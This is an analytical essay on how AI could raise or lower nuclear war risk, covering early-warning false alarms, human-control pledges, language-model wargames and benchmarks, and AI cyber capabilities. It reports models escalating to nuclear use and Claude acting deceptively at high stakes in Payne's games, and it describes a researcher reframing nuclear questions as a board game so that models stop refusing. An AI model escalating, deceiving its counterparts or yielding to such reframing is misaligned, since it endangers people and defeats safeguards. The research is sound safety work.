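People on both sides of this argument accept that AI could help. Fausto, despite his worries, agreed that it might improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately. AI's potential to support human decisions and help prevent nuclear war was one of the main themes of a July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war, according to a participant's account published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that the fear of AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic dangers.

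The near misses suggest that useful software might give officers checkable reasons to doubt an alarm, which a probability alone does not provide. In 1995, a program that compared every launch with the notices on file could have shown the Russian radar crews Norway's notice about its research rocket. In 1979, a program might have flagged that the apparent attack closely matched a test scenario. Neither task needs especially advanced AI.

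Fewer false alarms may not make war by mistake less likely, because leaders might become more likely to act on each one. The yearly risk is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. If AI cuts the number tenfold, the risk falls unless leaders become at least ten times as likely to act. On an ordinary day, leaders who would once have acted on one false alarm in 1,000 might act on one in 100 after they learn to trust the system, which would cancel the benefit.

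AI could do the most good in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous. If leaders would already act on half of all false alarms, greater trust in the warnings can at most double that share, so a tenfold cut in false alarms would still make the risk of acting on one at least five times smaller. This assumes, however, that the software is as accurate in a crisis as in peacetime. In a crisis, forces move in unusual ways, the enemy may be trying to deceive the sensors, and the data least resembles what the model was trained on. The case for AI in nuclear warning depends heavily on that assumption, which these conditions make nearly impossible to test.

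The risk also depends on how governments would use any time they gained. With twelve minutes to decide instead of nine, the president could wait for data from another sensor. But a government that trusted its warnings more might also feel safer keeping its missiles ready to launch on warning. Better warning would reduce the risk more reliably if it led governments to give up that policy.

### How people judge a nuclear strike

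Leaders bring biases to the decision, and software could exploit them. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans that tested several of these biases, including psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows, and the effect of judging choices side by side instead of one at a time. The biases raised support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose.

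The participants were not presidents, and no lives depended on their answers, but the results matter for the options step. A list of responses with projected casualties beside each one is a natural output for planning software. Even if every figure were correct, the list would encourage the kind of side-by-side comparison that increased support for a strike.

The psychologist Paul Slovic concludes that deception by AI, together with the mind's own deceptions, may make nuclear war inevitable unless governments eliminate the weapons, according to *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, an Arithmetic of Compassion page on his work. Slovic has studied psychic numbing for decades and has written with the security scholar Herbert Lin about nuclear decisions in the digital age. He treats risk reduction as a step towards abolition, not an alternative to it. The experiments support his concern about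 how people judge these choices, but they can't show that war is inevitable, since the same biases were present throughout the 81 years without a nuclear war.

### Automated threats

AI could mislead a person who has to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A government might also deliberately automate that decision to make its threats more believable.

Most nuclear threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons against any NATO country that came to help, NATO might assume that Moscow was bluffing, because carrying out the threat would break a strong taboo and could destroy Russia too. But if a computer would launch automatically once NATO intervened, the threat would no longer depend on whether Russia's leaders were willing to carry it out.

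*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an experiment that put this Estonian scenario to members of the British parliament and the general public. Respondents found Russia's threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia would carry it out through automation. This is worrying because it gives governments a reason to automate that is unrelated to speed or accuracy.

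The people in the experiment knew that the automation existed because it was part of the scenario. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine was switched on and nobody would switch it off at the last moment. Both are difficult to prove without showing the enemy how the system works. The government would also have to accept the risk of accidents. In the invented example above, a machine that fired on every alarm would have a 3.6% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake each year, about 15 times the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe.

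During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that watched for signs of a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer, who still had to make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz call this a defensive system, meant to guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack, but they fear that a state could use a more automatic version to back up aggression. In the United States, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the country needs its own dead hand for defense.

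Perimeter is also a reason to doubt that automation is always destabilizing. A leader who trusts that retaliation will happen even if he dies has less reason to launch quickly on an uncertain warning. That benefit depends on the system waiting for strong evidence of an attack and leaving the last officer in the chain free to refuse.

### What the pledges of human control cover

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in charge, but they have promised different things.

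| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | China, United States | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2024 | US Congress | AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's decisions takes "positive human actions" |
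| May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" |
| 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions |

The agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 16, 2024 is the best known of these commitments because it joined two rivals. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software could still detect an attack, judge it to be real and choose the targets, as long as a person then approved. The French, British and American wording is broader because it includes the information that goes into a decision. Neither statement defines how much a person has to do to be in control, and outsiders cannot check whether the governments comply.

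In June 2025, SIPRI found that just over half of the nine nuclear states, or five, had made an explicit statement of this kind. It based this count on the 2022 paper, the Chinese account of the meeting with Biden, and a blueprint from a summit on military AI in Seoul. Russia's 2026 statement would make six. Governments can also quietly drop such language. The first draft of a 2023 American declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, but Kimball notes that the published version does not.

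On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to make human control of nuclear command systems a common standard. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until governments eliminate nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also listed hallucinations, automation bias and shorter response times as possible causes of accidental use. The resolution is not legally binding.

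The vote was 118 in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. None of the nuclear-armed states voted in favor. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already pledged to maintain human control, so their votes against the resolution do not mean they want to let machines launch missiles. According to Mennesson and Harjani, the three governments objected that the resolution ignored the benefits AI could bring to NC3. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan objected that the resolution was too narrow and overlooked differences in how states run their systems. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents also wanted to avoid creating even non-binding expectations about their behavior.

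Another vote at the same meeting supports that suspicion. The Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations lists Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the opponents, but not France or the United Kingdom. France and the United Kingdom were willing to let the Assembly discuss military AI in general, and objected only to including nuclear command. The United States objected more broadly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's fear of "a global governance regime" for AI.

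There has been little progress since. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, failed to address AI in nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On December 4, 2026, the 75 countries in a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear states boycotted the meeting, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

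### Firebreaks and fail-safe reviews

Most of the dangers above would remain even if the pledge were kept perfectly. A president who orders a launch because he believes a false software warning of incoming missiles is still a human making the decision. Kimball calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but clearly insufficient, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that governments must turn the principle into working safeguards.

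Kimball proposes "firebreaks", meaning barriers that stop a nuclear launch or an escalation towards one unless a person approves it. He would keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, so that a software error could not spread from one to the other. This would prevent a launch that nobody ordered, but the president could still order one because of a false warning, since people would relay the warning to him.

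Two of his other proposals deal with that problem better. One is to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a conflict, which would keep it out of the options step. The other is to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. If leaders don't have to decide before the first warhead lands, they have more time to find out that an alarm is false. This would help with mistakes by AI, a 46-cent chip or a tired officer, but it has little to do with AI specifically, and critics have always worried that missiles would be destroyed on the ground. Strategic Command could adopt the other firebreaks without settling that dispute.

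A fail-safe review is a systematic search for ways in which someone could use nuclear weapons by mistake or without authority. The US government held one in the early 1990s, led by the former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered a new independent review in its defense act for 2022. A review that covered AI would start by listing all the software that affects each step from sensor reading to launch order, including software in conventional networks that nuclear forces share. Reviewers would then look for supposedly independent sensors that depend on the same model or data.

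Reviewers could also measure human control, rather than assume it, by giving officers a confident but false AI assessment during an exercise, without telling them it was part of the test, and counting how many rejected it. If nearly everyone accepted it, the human in the loop would be adding very little, whatever the official policy. The exercise would need strict separation from the live warning system, because a test caused the 1979 alarm.

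Governments would keep most of the results secret, so a review by one side would do little to reassure the other. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests some modest exchanges that could start before any treaty: sharing national principles for human control, giving notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and agreeing on how to communicate after an incident involving AI. Rivals could do all of this without revealing how their warning systems work. But Norway also gave Russia notice before its 1995 rocket launch, and the notice did not reach the radar operators. Exchanges about AI would help only if the information reached the officers on duty.

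## What do AI models do in simulated nuclear crises?

An AI system that drafted options for a president would influence the decision even if a human made it, so researchers have begun to test what language models choose in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five models in charge of fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts (214 in a later version) in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. The models and experts often made similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive.

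### Payne's tournament

The best-known experiment since then is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and the other had a bigger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

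On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Any action at the level of nuclear signaling or above had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more forceful, and only the side that took it knew this was an accident.

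In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic strike on cities.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
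| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models reached all-out war three times, but only Gemini did so on purpose. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, and accidents turned both into all-out attacks. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Opponents backed down only about a quarter of the time when faced with nuclear threats or strikes. Claude was deceptive mostly at high stakes. It did what it had announced 84% of the time when stakes were low, but usually went further than it had announced once it was making serious nuclear moves.

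Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six open-ended games. In one of the games with a deadline, its reasoning on the last turn was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat."

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the accompanying stories. In one story, the players read that success required "decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." In another, they read that when a regime faces destruction, "all options must be considered." A model that turns to nuclear weapons after reading this may just be doing what the story called for.

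The rules also favoured escalation. A model that conceded would lose territory and gain nothing, so it is not very surprising that none did. An all-out strike could win the game, because the rules treated it as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. Accidents could only make an action more forceful, and could turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike. The 95% figure covers everything ranked above limited nuclear use, including two kinds of threat, so it may count some games in which no model fired a nuclear weapon.

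### A benchmark of single decisions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, avoided most of these problems by asking for one decision at a time. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about building, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. They varied the wording and which real country was making the decision, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for 380,560 responses.

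In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of responses that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its responses, and Claude never did.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may be sensible because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike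 had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

A model's answers about escalation were a poor guide to its views on other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate with arms control in 69% of responses. (That figure may be partly an artifact of a yes-or-no question. When the researchers reran a few arms-control prompts with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses and proposed cooperating on conditions.)

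The benchmark's nuclear-use rate of below 2% is a share of answers, while Payne's 95% is a share of games, so the two can't be compared directly. Each of Payne's games involved about 31 choices. If every choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98^31). Payne counts 28 choices at or above the tactical threshold that were followed by another turn, out of about 650 choices. Even if both sides had also made such a choice at the end of every game, these would make up about 11% of all choices. The models in Payne's games still chose nuclear use more often than those in the benchmark, but much of the apparent gap comes from the different ways of counting.

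### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of the question affects models' advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt stated that the leaders they were advising expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the contest as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. The table shows how often four of the models launched, out of 30 runs each.

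| Model | Losing: English | Losing: Japanese | Even: English | Even: Japanese | Winning: English | Winning: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The language Sonnet reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave it the English prompt for the winning position, it launched 93% of the time if told to do all its thinking in English and 37% if told to think in Japanese. The 93% figure is odd, because Sonnet had launched only 40% of the time without any instruction about how to think.

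Touchent suggests that the memory of the atomic bombings is more present in Japanese, which has a prefix, with no English equivalent, for people, pianos, streetcars and other things the bombs damaged. This explanation is a guess, since outsiders can't inspect the training data. Using Japanese is also not a dependable safeguard, because five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

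### Where does the escalation come from?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises with wargames, argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026) that games between models provide data about models, not leaders. In their view, wargames are meant to show how people with real careers, habits and fears make decisions under pressure.

They also think it's unsurprising that models escalate. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war after it starts. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

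League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the games instead. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list, so they don't claim to know why their results differ from Payne's. They estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model could separate the effects.

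The earlier US–China study offers some support for their idea. In an account for the Carnegie Council (2024), its researchers describe a model that was more likely to open fire when told to avoid friendly casualties.

But goals can't be the whole explanation. In one of Payne's scenarios, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going past nuclear signaling, while a game between Claude and Gemini with the same briefing reached threats against cities within 16 turns. Touchent changed only the language and got very different results. Training probably also matters. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the most escalatory model in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues was the only one not trained on human feedback. Payne suspects that this kind of training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline.

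If League and Dawson are right, that would be good news about the models but not very reassuring about their use, because a government would also give its AI adviser goals, probably ones much like "resolve this dispute on our terms."

### No human players, and old models

Payne calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but he is comparing a game with real crises. League and Dawson point out that human players are also more inclined to act in a wargame than leaders are in reality. A fair comparison would be with people playing the same game, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues provide. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that such systematic comparisons are still scarce. Payne suggests, perhaps rightly, that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but human players in a wargame aren't afraid of dying either.

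Developers have since replaced the models in all these experiments, so the exact percentages are out of date, but better models do not necessarily escalate less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a study of twelve models from 2025 in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a non-nuclear dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, and an appeal to norms greatly reduced escalation.

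The little evidence from late 2026 comes from one writer's informal test. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery to save 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The models have changed, but their answers still seem to depend heavily on details of the question.

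### Advice and launch authority

These results matter most when AI advises human decision-makers. Peter Rautenbach expects the final say in the large nuclear states to stay mostly with humans, so he thinks it is vital to find out where AI's influence on their decisions could be dangerous. There is some demand for AI advice. According to Futurism, Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, has heard commanders ask for help drawing on wargame results during a crisis.

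Inconsistent answers are a practical problem when a model is used as an adviser. Suppose that in a particular crisis a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time. An officer who asks five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of seeing that recommendation at least once. Someone who already wanted to make the threat could keep asking until the model recommended it, then show the president only that answer. Staff should therefore ask many times and report how often the model gave each answer.

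Repeating a test can't reveal a bias that affects every answer. League and Dawson compare such repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Testers would also need to vary the deadline, goals, language and country. They would need to test the exact system officers would use, since its instructions and documents could change its behavior. Scale AI acknowledges in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that even good results would not by themselves show that a model was ready to inform national-security decisions.

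Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would keep wargames that use language models out of planning and crisis response unless they come with an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe. Panda and Reddie would let models play supporting roles, writing scenarios and helping referee games between people. Matlin objects that a model acting as referee determines what happens in the game. That matters little in a training exercise, but in a game that tests a war plan, a biased referee could make a bad plan look good.

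The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of these nuclear experiments measured whether a model's advice changes an official's decision. Automation bias suggests that some officials would follow the advice. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry more that AI will overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their existing blind spots. Researchers could test whether AI advice changes decisions by running the same crisis with two groups of officers and giving only one group an AI adviser.

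The experiments provide much less evidence about launch authority. Payne writes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear states as having promised "in some form" to keep humans in control, a looser count than SIPRI's. The 95% figure therefore doesn't estimate the chance that AI will start a nuclear war, and it can't be converted into a value for m, the factor by which AI multiplies nuclear risk. A low score in such a game would be just as poor a reason to trust a model with the decision, since GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline than in open-ended ones.

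## How do AI cyber capabilities add to the risk?

Someone can use an AI model to break into the computers a country depends on, which can affect a nuclear crisis even if the model advises no one. Such cyberattacks could change both parts of the expression m × N + A. They would count toward A if they killed millions of people by shutting down power and water, and they would raise m if they led a government to misjudge whether it faced a nuclear strike.

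### What the models can do

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest Claude model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

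Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. In September, OpenAI likewise limited the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers after deciding it had reached a "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

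Both companies benefit from publicity about how powerful their models are, so independent tests matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over.

| Test | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
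| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy: a network with stronger security | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports the April result, and Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports the May results. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Zero Energy is more convincing evidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy's designers had not planted a way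 in, so the models had to find their own.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the December test, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The April simulation also had no defenders watching the network and responding, which a bank or an army would have. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10), but only if the failed attempts don't alert defenders.

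Safeguards and restricted access work only while a model's developer controls it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber skills as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models of similar ability would become available between August and November 2026.

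### The December 2026 disclosure

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets people check who sent them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages. The other worked only on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

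On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications, gave a more serious warning, urging operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. In their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (2026), the NSA and two other agencies added that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning "quite rare" (quoted in Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

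The NSA did not name the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume the worst about anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common methods (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the NSA's guidance allowed larger versions of RSA as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), which suggests that the agency did not consider RSA broken in general. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

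On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, thought it would remain "the domain of national security," and told people not to worry about their bank accounts. His assessment is less reassuring about nuclear risk, since states are the attackers most interested in military networks.

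Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but they do not affect the new US post-quantum standards. They are also unrelated to a theoretical attack that Anthropic had published on November 30, which targets some newer algorithms. The companies had told the US government first, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The companies also now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

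Withholding the methods keeps them from attackers, but it also prevents most experts from checking how serious the problem is. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code to see whether it works. Without the methods, outsiders cannot do this. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Soghoian argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk publicly, because people without solid information panic and make expensive mistakes.

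The secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third with a similar model might too, and every rival now knows from the announcement that the search is worthwhile. But the governments could hardly have asked thousands of organizations to replace their cryptography quickly without giving a reason.

### From a cyberattack to mass death

A cyberattack could lead to a catastrophe in three main ways. Each includes steps that have already happened and at least one that nobody has seen.

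| Route | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure fails | Hackers have cut off electricity and disrupted hospitals; AI models have taken over simulated networks | An outage wide and long enough to kill millions |
| Leaders misread or distrust their warning and command systems | False data has reached warning displays by accident | Hackers corrupt these systems, or fear of hackers changes a launch decision |
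| A government mistakes spying for preparation for a nuclear strike | Nuclear and conventional forces share systems; states break into each other's government networks | The government responds with nuclear weapons |

**Infrastructure.** In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. Engineers restored it by operating equipment by hand. A much larger attack is conceivable. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most of the project's partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But one in ten of those people would have to die to reach 10 million deaths, the threshold for a nuclear catastrophe. Deaths on that scale would probably require weeks or months without power or clean water, over an area too large for outside help to reach.

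Varied equipment has given utilities some protection, because attackers need to learn how each system works. AI could weaken that protection by doing the work of many specialist teams at once. To cause a catastrophe, though, an attack would have to keep many different utilities shut down while their engineers tried to restart them, and no test has shown that a model could do this. A death toll of 800 million, the threshold in the main AI forecasts, would require failures across several continents.

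**Warning and command.** No hacker is publicly known to have put false data into a nuclear warning system. The alarm of November 1979 shows only that false data can look convincing once it is in the system. States keep many of these systems separate from the internet, so an AI model's success against an ordinary company's network is limited evidence that it could reach them.

Fear of hacking could do damage even if no hacking took place. In the invented crisis described earlier, one sensor reports an attack and an equally good, independent sensor detects nothing. The second sensor's silence cuts the chance of a real attack from 91% to 9%. But if the officers think there is a probability c that an enemy launching a real attack would first have used hackers to silence that sensor, their estimate of the chance that it would be silent during an attack rises from 0.01 to c + 0.01 × (1 − c).

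| Suspected chance that an attacker silenced the second sensor | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 83% |

A suspicion of only 10% therefore removes most of the reassurance that the second sensor gave. This is worrying because officers dismissed the 1979 alarm mainly by checking other sensors.

Mistrust can also make leaders more cautious. If officers think hackers might have faked the alarm and raise their estimate of the false-alarm rate tenfold, their estimate of the chance that a single alarm in the crisis is real falls from 91% to 50%. The effect of AI hacking on the risk of a mistaken launch therefore depends partly on whether officers distrust the alarms more than the evidence against them. AI hacking could also make officers doubt whether an order or an all-clear message is authentic, since recipients use cryptography to check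 the sender. The US and British governments have not said that the December weaknesses affect nuclear command.

**Misread intrusions.** James Acton's 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* describes the danger of attacks on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state that attacks such a system to win a conventional war may not know that the system has a nuclear role, so it may not expect its opponent to fear a nuclear strike.

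Cyber operations make this worse because someone who breaks into a network to spy can often use the same access to disable it later. The side that discovers the intruder has to guess which was intended. In 2020, US officials discovered that hackers, later identified as Russian intelligence, had broken into the networks of many government agencies, including the Energy Department agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. The department found the intrusion only in business networks, and there was no military crisis. But the United States and Russia were not at war, and officials had weeks to investigate. Nobody has seen how a nuclear state would react to a similar discovery during a war.

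AI could make such discoveries more common by making break-ins easier and by helping defenders detect them. If AI doubled both the number of intrusions and the share that defenders detect, a frightened government would have four times as many discoveries to misread. Better defense would still be worthwhile, but it would not remove this danger unless governments also separated their nuclear and conventional networks. General Cotton hopes that AI could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, which would be a move in the opposite direction.

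### The damage so far

The most expensive cyberattack on record, NotPetya, did not involve modern AI. Russian military intelligence released the malware in June 2017 to attack Ukraine, but it spread around the world and back into Russia. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Nobody is known to have died as a direct result, but other cyberattacks have contributed to some deaths. King's College Hospital, a London hospital trust, reported that a long wait for a blood test during a 2024 attack on a laboratory company was one factor in a patient's death.

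Anthropic estimates that cybercrime may cost around $500 billion a year, but losses that large do not show that a cyberattack could kill people on the scale of a nuclear war. The two atomic bombs dropped on Japan killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945.

The Record reported that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is poor evidence that AI has made attackers more capable, but better evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they give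 AI tools access to valuable systems. That is relevant to armed forces doing the same.

UN investigators have reported for years that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programs. Cybercrime could therefore increase N, the nuclear risk without AI, even if no hacker ever interferes with a warning system.

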